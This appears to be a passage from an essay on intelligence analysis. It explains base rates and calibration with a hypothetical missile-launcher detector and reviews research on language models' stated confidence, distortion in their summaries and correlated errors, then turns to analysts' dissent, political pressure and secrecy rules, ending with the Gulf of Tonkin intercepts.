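In 100,000 tiles there are 100 launchers, and the detector finds 95 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the other 99,900 tiles, which is 999. Only 95 of its 1,094 detections are real, or about 9 per cent. In symbols:

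P(launcher | detection) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

The claim that the detector "finds 95 per cent of launchers" means that it has a 95 per cent chance of detecting a launcher that is there. An official could easily mistake this for the chance that a reported launcher is real, which is the figure a leader needs. That chance depends heavily on how rare launchers are. On the road outside a launcher garrison, where perhaps one tile in ten contains a launcher, about 91 per cent of the same detector's reports would be correct.

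A second sensor helps a great deal if it makes its mistakes independently. Suppose a radar with the same error rates checks every tile the detector flagged across the region. It confirms about 90 of the 95 real launchers and only about 10 of the 999 false alarms. When both sensors flag a tile, it contains a launcher about 90 per cent of the time.

But the things that fool a camera can also fool a radar. If a long fuel lorry looks like a launcher to both, the radar might confirm 20 per cent of the false alarms, or about 200. When both reported a launcher, they would then be right only 31 per cent of the time. And if the radar's software takes the detector's label as an input, its agreement may add no evidence. Lineage records can reveal this double counting.

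### Deception and missing data

Even a correct probability depends on the conditions under which the detector's error rates were measured. Testers usually count false alarms on fields, roads and ordinary vehicles. If the hostile state has parked inflatable launchers outside the garrison, the 1 per cent figure doesn't apply to them, because a good decoy should set off the detector nearly every time.

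The 95 per cent figure has a similar limit, because it covers only launchers that were visible in the test images. It excludes any launcher in a tunnel, under a net or outside the frame. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. A leader who hears that the software found two launchers has learned little about the total number.

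Deception and missing data affect the quality of the sources, so analytic confidence should reflect them. This gives leaders a good reason to ask for analytic confidence even when someone has calculated the probability correctly. The detector's score also doesn't indicate what the brigade intends, since a launcher leaving for an exercise looks much the same in an image as one leaving for war.

### How to measure calibration

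Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated detector gives 100 shapes a score of 0.9, about 90 of them are launchers. Every other score must also match the actual rate.

To measure it, testers collect many outputs for which they know the right answer and sort them into bands by score. They compare the average score in each band with the share that was right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases. The result is the expected calibration error:

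ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |average score in band b − share correct in band b|

Here nᵦ is the number of cases in a band and N is the total. Suppose a detector scores 100 shapes near 0.9, and 60 of them (60%) are launchers. It scores another 300 near 0.6, and 150 of them (50%) are launchers. The gaps between score and actual share are about 30 points in the first band and 10 in the second. The first band has a quarter of the cases, so the error is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10, or 15 points.

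The answer depends partly on where testers draw the bands, so many researchers also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. A lower score is better. A wrong answer given at 95 per cent has a squared difference of about 0.90, while one given at 60 per cent has 0.36. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25.

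A well-calibrated score can still be useless. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system can achieve an expected calibration error of zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer. For example, a launcher detector that is right 9 per cent of the time could label every detection 0.09. Those scores would be calibrated, but they would not help an analyst decide which image to open first. For that, the detector has to give real launchers higher scores than false alarms, an ability researchers call discrimination.

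Testers can measure the calibration of a launcher detector because they can collect thousands of labelled images. Few brigades have ever dispersed before a war, so when a system puts a percentage on the judgment that a brigade is "preparing for combat", there is almost no record to check that percentage against.

### Why calibration fails in a crisis

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as recounted in 2021 by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. The program had first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its scores implied 90 per cent.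 Simpson blamed the training data.

A user could not have told from the scores that conditions had changed. A detector calculates its score from the patterns it learned in training, and it can find strong matches in images unlike any its developers used.

Weather can have a similar effect on accuracy. According to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, cited by Air Force Times, the Maven targeting system identified objects with roughly 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer versions may do better, but a leader should still ask whether anyone has tested the launcher detector in cloudy weather.

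A crisis also changes how many launchers there are to find. If a brigade's dispersal raises the share of tiles with a launcher from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a detection is right about 49 per cent of the time, up from 9. An analyst who relied on the peacetime figure would underestimate the danger. But the brigade will probably also use nets and decoys. If these cut the detection rate to 50 per cent and raise the false alarm rate to 5 per cent, the chance that a detection is right falls back to about 9 per cent. The same score could therefore be much more likely to be right on one day than on the next.

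Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91 per cent of machine-learning models got worse over time, as new data diverged from their training data. They also describe a feedback loop in which a biased model influences where an agency collects its next images, those images share the bias, and the model's scores rise when it processes them. In the launcher case, satellites might keep photographing the roads where the detector predicts launchers and miss the forest where the brigade has gone.

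Engineers can correct a detector's confidence scores by comparing them with how often it is right on fresh examples, then rescaling them. This works well if the examples resemble the images the detector will process next. Early in a crisis, an agency may have few such examples, and it will not yet know which vehicles were launchers.

### Language models' stated confidence

A language model will give a percentage if someone asks how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this percentage is only more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right.

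*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models hold well-calibrated internal information about whether an answer is correct, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated figure to match the internal signal reduced the calibration error. In small models, the stated figure can be close to worthless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right.

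Larger models do better on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The expected calibration error ranged from about 7 points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, had an error of 5 points. Five of the models had worse Brier scores than they would have got by guessing at random and stating a confidence no higher than chance. The best models were slightly too cautious on the unanswerable questions, which is safer than being overconfident.

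Harder questions produce much worse results. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. In February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46 per cent correctly, with a calibration error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34 per cent correctly, with an error of 46 points. On ConfidenceBench, their errors were about 9 and 7 points. Scale AI, which runs the exam's leaderboard, uses a formula that gives more weight to large gaps, and some of the exam's official answers may be wrong, but these probably don't explain such a large difference. A figure from an easy test is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform on a hard intelligence question.

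Forecasts are closer to what a principal needs. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. When the models stated more than 90 per cent confidence, they were wrong 15 to 32 per cent of the time. The larger calibration errors Nel reports are less reliable, because the study seems to have mixed up two quantities. Nel asked the models for the chance that the answer was "yes", but some probably gave their confidence in whichever answer they had chosen. A model that answered "no" with 95 per cent confidence would then be scored as if it had given "yes" a 95 per cent chance, and would look badly wrong when the answer turned out to be "no".

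In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical problems that it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after checks, its average estimate of its chance of success was 62 per cent. It solved nine, or 10 per cent. The estimates still helped to rank the problems, since the model solved about 24 per cent of those it had rated at 75 per cent or more and 7 per cent of the rest.

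The way the model chose the problems probably made this gap larger. A system that picks cases by its own estimates tends to pick the ones it has overestimated. Warnings can be overestimated in the same way if software scans thousands of images and passes only the highest-scoring ones to an analyst.

Developers can train models to be better calibrated. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that training a small model on about 2,100 forecasting questions reduced its calibration error from 18.5 points to 12.8, lower than any of the leading models in the comparison. But Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, found a limit to such training when they taught ten models to predict their own accuracy. The models' confidence tracked how often they were right on questions similar to the training data, but on other subjects it tracked how consistent their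 answers were. In a crisis, which is likely to raise unfamiliar questions, a model could therefore state high confidence in a wrong answer because it would give the same answer every time.

Asking a second model is a weak check. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four leading systems made similar predictions but differed sharply in calibration. If two models both predict that the brigade will attack, they may agree because they share the same tendencies, and a figure of 80 per cent may be more reliable from one than from the other.

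### How people use and read probabilities

People also have trouble conveying how likely something is. In 1951 an American estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

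Numbers would have prevented that misunderstanding, but they don't make the underlying judgment better. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they said 90 per cent, the statements were true only 57 per cent of the time. For a random share of the answers, the officials used words such as "likely" instead of percentages, and they were about as overconfident.

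The officials were especially prone to believe false statements. Statements they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time, a gap of 22 points. At the other end of the scale, the gap was 33 points. This suggests that a leader has somewhat more reason to doubt a confident warning that something is happening than a confident claim that it isn't.

About two-thirds of the officials had worse Brier scores than if they had answered 50 per cent to everything. They could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman gave some of them a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Those who read it did somewhat better, with an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not.

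These surveys measured quick intuition, and finished assessments may be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were not confident enough. Another study, of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, found that the judgments were overconfident at first but later improved. So it would be unfair to assume that human analysts are always overconfident, or that their percentages are worse than a model's. An agency can find out only by comparing its judgments with what happened, and Friedman notes that US agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data.

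AI advice can also change how sure people feel. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but those with access to AI almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and their confidence was nearly twice as high. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The participants were not intelligence analysts, and the questions were chosen because the AI would get them wrong, so the results don't show that AI advice makes people less accurate in general.

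### Evidence that people mistake scores for judgments

There is little direct evidence that leaders or analysts treat a model score as an analytic judgment. The KGB's monthly VRYAN score is perhaps the closest historical case, but its influence on Soviet leaders is disputed. Simpson's example came from a test, and he didn't suggest that anyone had acted on the scores. Failures inside classified systems might never become public.

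*Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from the US government laboratory PNNL, says it remains unclear how analysts use uncertainty figures from AI models, or how much the figures affect their trust in the systems. Experiments have not settled these questions, and the report proposes research on how analysts use the figures.

Some proposals could make the confusion more likely. Hughes and colleagues suggest giving an AI model a single rating called "statistical confidence", which would add a fourth meaning to the word "confidence". Analysts would use the rating to help choose both the likelihood term and the statement of analytic confidence. That is defensible, since a poor detector weakens both, but a reader could not tell how much the rating had affected either. One official they interviewed also worried that detailed information about a tool might lead decision-makers to give the tool more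 weight and discard other sources.

The former analyst in The Cipher Brief suggests asking a language model for a likelihood and comparing it with the analysts' own. For example, the author asked ChatGPT about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, and it answered "Possible (30–50%)". Comparing the two estimates could start a useful argument among analysts. But ChatGPT's answer is on the same kind of scale as their judgments, so if someone copies it into a draft without a label, later readers could not tell that it came from a machine.

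### Questions about a confidence figure

A principal can separate the three quantities without any technical knowledge by asking:

- What exactly is 91 per cent likely? The answer should name an event, such as "this vehicle is a launcher" or "the brigade will attack".
- Did software or a person produce the number, and has a person checked it?
- When the software reports a launcher in a place like this, how often is there one?
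- Did the testers use images with this much cloud, from this angle, and with decoys?
- Did the second sensor detect the vehicle by itself, or did it use the first one's result?
- If your confidence is low, what is missing, when could we have it, and how far might it move your estimate?

In the launcher case, a good briefer might answer that 0.91 is the software's score for one vehicle and that no imagery analyst has opened the picture yet. Outside this garrison, about nine in ten detections have been right in clear weather, but nobody has tested the software under cloud. The analysts think combat preparation is likely, at around 60 per cent, but their confidence is low because they cannot rule out an exercise. A satellite that can take images through cloud will pass over in two hours.

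## Finding out who disagrees

When a briefer reports that "the analysts" see a chance of around 60 per cent that an adversary is preparing for combat, the analysts may disagree with one another. Some may be nearly certain of an attack while others expect an exercise. A leader can't tell this from the figure alone, but if she knows about the disagreement, she can ask each side for its reasons.

### How dissent reaches a leader

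An agency that rejects a judgment in a joint assessment can add its own view under its name, in a footnote or in the main text, as the State and Energy Departments did in 2002. The reader then knows that specialists have studied the evidence and reached a different conclusion.

*What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026), a former CIA analyst's account of political pressure on intelligence, credits ICD 203 with strengthening protections for minority views. But the directive has only one sentence on differences between agencies.

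Other methods create disagreement on purpose. In alternative analysis, analysts start from a different assumption, such as that the activity is an exercise, and see how well it explains the evidence. A red team plays the adversary and works out how a hostile commander would hide or fake his preparations. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing judgment whether or not she agrees with it.

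Israel's military intelligence set up a permanent devil's advocate unit after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in 1973, and the Dutch defence intelligence service has also used devil's advocates. *Intelligence Supervision* (Michael, 2024), a review of a book about the Israeli unit, calls the devil's advocate's job "difficult, intricate, and indispensable".

It is hard to show that any of this works. Israel still had its devil's advocates when Hamas surprised it in October 2023. But people can ignore a devil's advocate's warning, and no one can count the surprises that such a unit has prevented. Laboratory evidence is a little discouraging. In an experiment published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, a sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking in a group than someone playing devil's advocate did.

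### How 20 and 80 become 50

Suppose ten analysts put the chance of combat preparation at 20 per cent and ten others put it at 80. Software that averages their estimates reports 50, which is a "roughly even chance" on the ICD 203 scale. A principal would conclude that the analysts can't tell, although all twenty lean clearly one way or the other. If all twenty had said 50, the average would be the same. Only the spread distinguishes the two cases, with a standard deviation of 30 points in the first and zero in the second.

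Averaging makes sense if the principal has no idea which group is right, because 50 is then a safer guess than either figure. Whatever the brigade does, one group will have a Brier score of 0.04 and the other 0.64, so picking a group at random gives 0.34 on average. The combined estimate always scores 0.25, which is better.

But she can often find out more. Perhaps the groups differ only over a public notice that the hostile state has scheduled an exercise. The first group believes the notice and the second thinks it is a cover story. Checking whether the other units named in the notice have moved could then push the estimate close to 20 or 80. That would be worth delaying a decision for an hour, but someone who sees only the 50 doesn't know that there is anything to check.

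The average can also be badly wrong when the groups hold different evidence. Suppose both groups started at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. The first has seen only the radio call, which multiplied its odds by 2.25, to 1 to 4 (20 per cent). The second has seen only the satellite image, which multiplied its odds by 36, to 4 to 1 (80 per cent). The principal hears the average, 50 per cent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, an analyst who had both would multiply 1/9 by 2.25 and by 36, which gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

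Majority voting discards even more information. If eleven analysts put the probability of combat preparations at 55 per cent and nine put it at 5, a yes-or-no vote produces "preparing for combat", although the average estimate is below 33 per cent.

A shared database can hide disagreement before anyone averages the analysts' judgements or takes a vote. Suppose one agency's analyst identifies a vehicle outside a garrison as a launcher, and another agency's analyst thinks it is a fuel lorry. If the record has one field for the vehicle's type, the software keeps the newer entry or the one with the higher score. Every agency then works from that record, so their agreement looks like corroboration.

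Software could just as easily keep both views. A record for the launcher warning might look like this:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of combat preparation | 20% | 80% |
| Main reason | The brigade left in the same week last year | It has never asked for this much fuel |
| Would change its mind if | Warheads left their storage site | The other units in the exercise moved too |

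A principal could read this in half a minute. It would also need names, so that she could send for someone from each group.

### Qualifications lost in summaries

A language model that summarises analysts' views can remove the disagreement between them. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned a finding about some people into one about people in general, put a past-tense result into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. In an intelligence summary, similar changes would turn "one of three sources said" into "sources say" and "launchers left" into "launchers are leaving", or add advice to raise the alert level that no analyst had given.

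Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models overgeneralised least. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors, and found that the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies did not help, and in the comparison across all the abstracts it nearly doubled the odds. Some of these changes are harmless, since a switch to the present tense is often justified, and the study did not assess whether the broader claims were true.

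Newer models have the same weakness. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models preserved the certainty of sentences they rewrote. In one example, a radiologist listed lung disease as a possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and the model's paraphrase gave it as the explanation. Most of the five main models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.7, changed the certainty of 56 per cent of the scientific findings it rewrote as news, and raised it in 32 per cent.

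Radiology is the closest match to imagery analysis, because radiologists and imagery analysts both write cautious sentences about pictures. Models altered fewer of the radiology sentences, between 12 and 38 per cent, but the changes built up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty in 20 per cent of cases after one paraphrase and in 40 per cent after five. A judgment about the launchers could easily go through five rewrites between the imagery desk and the president.

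Other results are more reassuring. When the models worked on whole radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 per cent of the sentences, though Belem and colleagues had validated that measurement less carefully. Human journalists also changed the certainty of about a quarter of the scientific findings they reported. All the figures depend on a language model's judgments of which text sounds more certain. Its judgments matched the average view of human volunteers better than a typical volunteer's did, but the volunteers often disagreed with one another.

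Nobody has found a simple fix. When models were explicitly told to preserve certainty, the instruction made them raise it about as often as they lowered it, but they still changed it in roughly 40 per cent of rewrites. Peters and Chin-Yee found that reducing the randomness of a model's output made overgeneralisation much less likely, but Belem and colleagues found that it made distorted certainty more common. The two studies used different models and measures, so an agency would have to test the randomness setting on its own reports.

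AI summaries can also weaken a minority's view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarize 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. The opinions of people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's. That gap is small, but randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002 in a comparison run for a second definition of minority views, based on unusual wording or reasoning. The gap may be partly because people who felt outnumbered tended to write less confidently. Summaries could also underrepresent the view of an analyst who dissents in hesitant language.

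A summary that gave each opinion space in proportion to its support would still serve a leader badly if the dissenters were the real experts, as they were in the 2002 dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

### Whether AI makes conclusions more alike

Dissent may also disappear earlier if analysts who use the same assistant come to think alike. No published experiment on intelligence analysts' conclusions settles this, but there are some experiments on other writers.

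Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 use a chatbot as they wished and gave the other 45 no AI. People who had the chatbot write much of their text were 69 per cent more likely to take no side than those without AI, and their essays were more alike. The essays of people who used the chatbot only for information or advice were about as varied as those written without AI.

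The participants decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot, so those with no strong opinion may have been happier to let it write. A second test avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 students' essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, and compared the students' own revisions with revisions by three models. The students made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger ones in much the same direction. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. A model told to correct the grammar deleted "perhaps" and added a condition of its own.

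The same team also studied experts by comparing reviews of papers submitted to a large AI conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed to a language model. The reviews attributed to a model had scores one point higher on average and focused less on whether the research was clear or important. Intelligence managers who review drafts do a similar job, so this is perhaps the most worrying result for them.

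In the launcher case, twenty analysts who asked the same assistant for a first draft might all give estimates near 60 per cent. Even a careful reader would mistake the small spread for consensus. Analysts could reduce the risk by writing down their own estimate and main reason before they open the assistant. This takes a few minutes, and the results of Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that they could then safely use the tool as a reference.

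### Objections that a machine writes

AI could also produce more dissenting arguments than agencies do now. In seconds, a model can argue that observed activity is an exercise, a bluff or an evacuation, and list what analysts should expect to see if each explanation is true. A red team might need days to do this. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that assistants with different roles may expose writers to a wider range of ideas than one general assistant, but may also distract them.

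When most models get a question wrong, a few sometimes get it right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model was right. Some of those correct answers were probably luck, because so many models were choosing from a few options. Still, an analyst who wants a list of possibilities to investigate would benefit from reading all 15 answers.

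Taking a vote among the models was much less useful. The majority's answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, so a leader would have learned little from hearing that most of them agreed.

Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities. If 15 models' biases on each question were independent, averaging their estimates should cut the typical bias by a factor of about 3.9, the square root of 15. On one set of questions, averaging did not cut it at all. Possible causes include similar training text and the way people wrote the questions. Mistakes in the answer key explained only a small part of the shared error.

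Models bought from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no direct link between the models. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

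Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. The 0.77 deserves less weight than it might appear to, because Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The outcome is the same for every model, so the errors would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. If half the events happen and two forecasters vary at random with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors will correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. The figures for people may have been calculated differently.

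Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT appeared, and found none. The test was too weak to rule out a small effect.

Whether a machine's objection counts as dissent depends on what the leader learns from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency dissents from 30 per cent of the joint judgments that turn out wrong and 10 per cent of those that turn out right. A leader who thought a judgment had an 80 per cent chance of being right should lower that to 57 per cent when she hears that the agency objects, even before she reads its argument. An objection is three times as likely when the judgment is wrong, so odds of 4 to 1 that it is right become 4 to 3.

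A model told to argue against a judgment will produce an objection whether the judgment is right or wrong, so the fact that it objected is no reason for a leader to change her mind. The same is true of a human devil's advocate, which may be one reason why sincere dissenters have more effect.

The content of a model's objection can still matter. If the output includes the fact that the brigade left its garrison in the same week last year, an analyst can check the date, and the fact counts no matter who or what found it. But somebody has to check it, and somebody has to defend it in person if the leader wants to pursue the point. A model has no separate sources and no reputation to lose, so the leader has a real dissent when an analyst has examined the model's argument, accepted it and put her name to it.

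AI can write alternatives with little effort, which is also a danger. A hurried office could meet ICD 203's standard on alternatives with a page of generated text, and the assessment would appear to have survived a challenge that no one had seriously made.

### Pressure on people who dissent

Agencies can record dissent only if analysts dare to voice it. In January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the US agencies' joint assessments, whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. The answer mattered to the administration's legal case for deporting migrants. Curlee, who relayed the request as a White House official, recounts that the council concluded Venezuela's government had not directed the gang to come.

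According to emails described by Just Security, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, told the council to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. The council softened the wording but kept its judgment. In May 2025, within days of the revised text's release, Gabbard fired the council's acting chair and his deputy. She also moved the council to her own headquarters. A spokesperson quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations said the move would end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence.

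In August 2025 Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 people. One of them, who had spent 41 years in intelligence, recalls in The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet* finding out from a friend's email, with no warning or explanation. Intelligence jobs require a clearance, so losing it can end a career. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports. It said the reports fell short of analytic standards and were not politically independent. Former officials who read the three reports the agency published questioned that explanation, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*.

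The effect on analysts is harder to measure. The CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity, an official who hears complaints about bias, surveys staff every year. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* quotes a report in The Atlantic that the number of staff worried about political influence has risen significantly since President Trump returned to office. The survey is voluntary, its results are unpublished, and nobody outside the agency knows how many people replied.

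The problem predates 2025. In a 2015 survey at US Central Command, cited by The Intercept (2024), more than 65 per cent of respondents believed that someone had suppressed or distorted their analysis, though the reasons they gave included ordinary editorial disagreement. In documents released by Gabbard and reported by The Washington Times (2025), an analyst said that a supervisor had pressed her to change her views on Russia's role in the 2016 election. Curlee, a strong critic of the Trump administration, accepts that the 2016 assessment had faults. She also describes giving way to pressure herself in Baghdad in 2005. A general sat down at her laptop an hour before he was due to speak to President Bush, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the result, which she did.

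Analysts can complain to the ombudsman at ODNI, who can arbitrate and start inquiries, according to ODNI's *Independent IC Analytic Ombudsman's on Politicization of Intelligence*. But in a survey published by ODNI, only 63 per cent of respondents across the intelligence agencies knew what their own agency's ombudsman was for. Curlee's larger objection is that the ODNI ombudsman reports to the leadership that may be causing the problem. She wants Congress to give the post the protections of an inspector general and direct access to the oversight committees. She also proposes writing the analytic standards into law and requiring any agency that withdraws a report to explain why and preserve the dissents.

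AI makes preserving objections more important. If an agency removes a withdrawn report from the archive that its language model searches, the model's summary will omit the objections in that report, and the analyst who asked for the summary will have no reason to think there were any. The model also cannot retrieve doubts that analysts were too frightened to write down.

Better records may also frighten analysts. If a system logs each analyst's estimate under her name, a principal could find the one analyst who thought the launchers were leaving for an exercise, but a vengeful director could also find her years later. An agency could show the principal only the analyst's office and expertise and have the ombudsman keep her name, but the principal would then need the ombudsman's help to question her.

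## When secrecy rules hide the sources

A principal who finds the analyst behind a judgment may still not get an answer. Secrecy rules may forbid the analyst from describing her source to the principal's adviser, or may have kept her from seeing the source's report.

### Who can see a source

A security clearance means that a government trusts someone with secrets up to a certain level, such as top secret. To read particular information at that level, she must also have a "need to know", meaning that her job requires it. The people who hold the information usually decide whether she needs it.

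The most sensitive material is kept in compartments, which are open only to people individually admitted to them. Agents' reports, intercepted communications and covert operations often have their own compartments. Under a further rule, called originator control, a reader can't forward a report or quote it in her own assessment without permission from the agency that produced it.

In the launcher case, the satellite image might be widely available, while the radio call is in a signals compartment and the story about cancelled leave is in a human-source compartment. An analyst cleared only for the signals compartment would see two of the three pieces of evidence and might not know that the third exists.

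In the United States, access normally looks something like this:

| Reader | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| President | Finished judgments with brief source descriptions, and anything else on request | Whatever the president doesn't know to ask for |
| Adviser | Finished assessments, and some raw reports in her own compartments | Other compartments and agents' names |
| All-source analyst | Raw reports in her compartments, with source descriptors | Agents' names and handlers' files |
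| Legislator on an intelligence committee | Finished assessments and briefings | Most raw reports and some details of the most sensitive operations |

Other legislators usually see less, but any senator may review the classified annex on the intelligence budget in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), subject to the committee's rules.

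There is good reason for such limits, since an agent's safety depends partly on how few people know about him. The Soviets arrested Oleg Penkovsky six days after Marshall Carter cited his material to Kennedy's advisers, and later executed him, though nothing links the arrest to that meeting.

Protecting a source can also mislead honest readers. Suppose the handler calls the relative "a person with family ties to the military" in one report and "a source with indirect access to the brigade" in the next. An analyst could easily count him as two sources. In the earlier arithmetic, that mistake raised the estimated chance of combat preparation from 31 to 64 per cent. The handler could prevent it by giving the relative the same code number in every report. But anyone who stole the reports could then collect everything the relative had said and perhaps work out who he was.

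### The Gulf of Tonkin intercepts

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack. President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam, and the Senate passed, with two dissenting votes, a resolution that gave him a legal basis for a much larger war.

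The second attack never happened. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history written for the National Security Agency's classified journal, Robert Hanyok used the agency's own intercepts to show that the North Vietnamese navy spent the night salvaging boats damaged on 2 August.

Before the shooting, American analysts at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, intercepted part of a message about boats preparing for "military operations". It named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase could also mean a long journey. The analysts warned the destroyers that the North Vietnamese were planning to attack them. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, did not know that the warning was an interpretation. Navy analysts in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling, but they sent their version at a lower priority, and it came out after the destroyers had stopped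 firing.

Herrick soon reported that he had many doubts about the attack. That afternoon in Washington, an NSA translation seemed to confirm the attack. In it, a North Vietnamese naval officer appeared to report shooting down two planes and losing two ships. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs listed five reasons to believe the attack had happened, two of which came from this one translation.

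Hanyok concluded that the NSA had combined two separate messages into one. In the first, according to the station in the Philippines, the North Vietnamese reported losing two "comrades", not two ships, and were probably describing the fighting on 2 August. In the second, they were probably describing American flares and gunfire seen from a distance. The NSA also left out of its translation the time the North Vietnamese filed the message, which was only about an hour after the destroyers opened fire and too early for a report on the whole battle.

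Johnson heard about one of these problems. He recalled in his memoirs that experts had told him the phrase might mean two boats or two men. The NSA's later summaries gave officials little chance to find the others. They omitted nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intercepts, including those about the salvage work, and did not cite the reports they quoted, although such summaries were supposed to have source notes. McNamara found one summary insufficient and asked for more on 6 August, the day after American aircraft bombed North Vietnam. The NSA asked its listening stations for everything they had, but they had nothing to add.

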